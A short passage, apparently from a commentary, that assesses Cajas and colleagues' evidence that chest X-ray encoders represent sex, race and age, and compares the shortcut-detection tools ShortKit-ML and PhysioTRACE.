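Linear probes detected sex in most of the X-ray encoders but race in none. Other detectors did flag race, so Cajas and colleagues infer that the encoders represent it in a more distributed or nonlinear form. If so, an audit that used only linear probes would miss it.

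However, the evidence for race is weaker than the counts suggest. For three of the four encoders on MIMIC-CXR, only two of the ten remaining detectors, a clustering method and a frequency test, flagged race. The frequency test also raised false alarms on all artificial data with 512 dimensions, and one of these encoders, RAD-DINO, has 768. In every encoder, exactly the same detectors flagged age as flagged race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the fixed thresholds. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree eliminated false alarms on the artificial data, but none of the MIMIC-CXR results in the table meets that requirement.

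ShortKit-ML is useful early in an investigation because it can screen an encoder for several attributes before anyone has built a classifier. PhysioTRACE is useful later because it measures whether decisions change, but it needs a specific task, a suspected attribute and test data for every combination of the two. Cajas and colleagues caution that finding a sensitive attribute in a representation does not necessarily mean that a model relies on it or that its predictions cause harm. A high count is therefore a reason to run a reliance test on the head that doctors would use.
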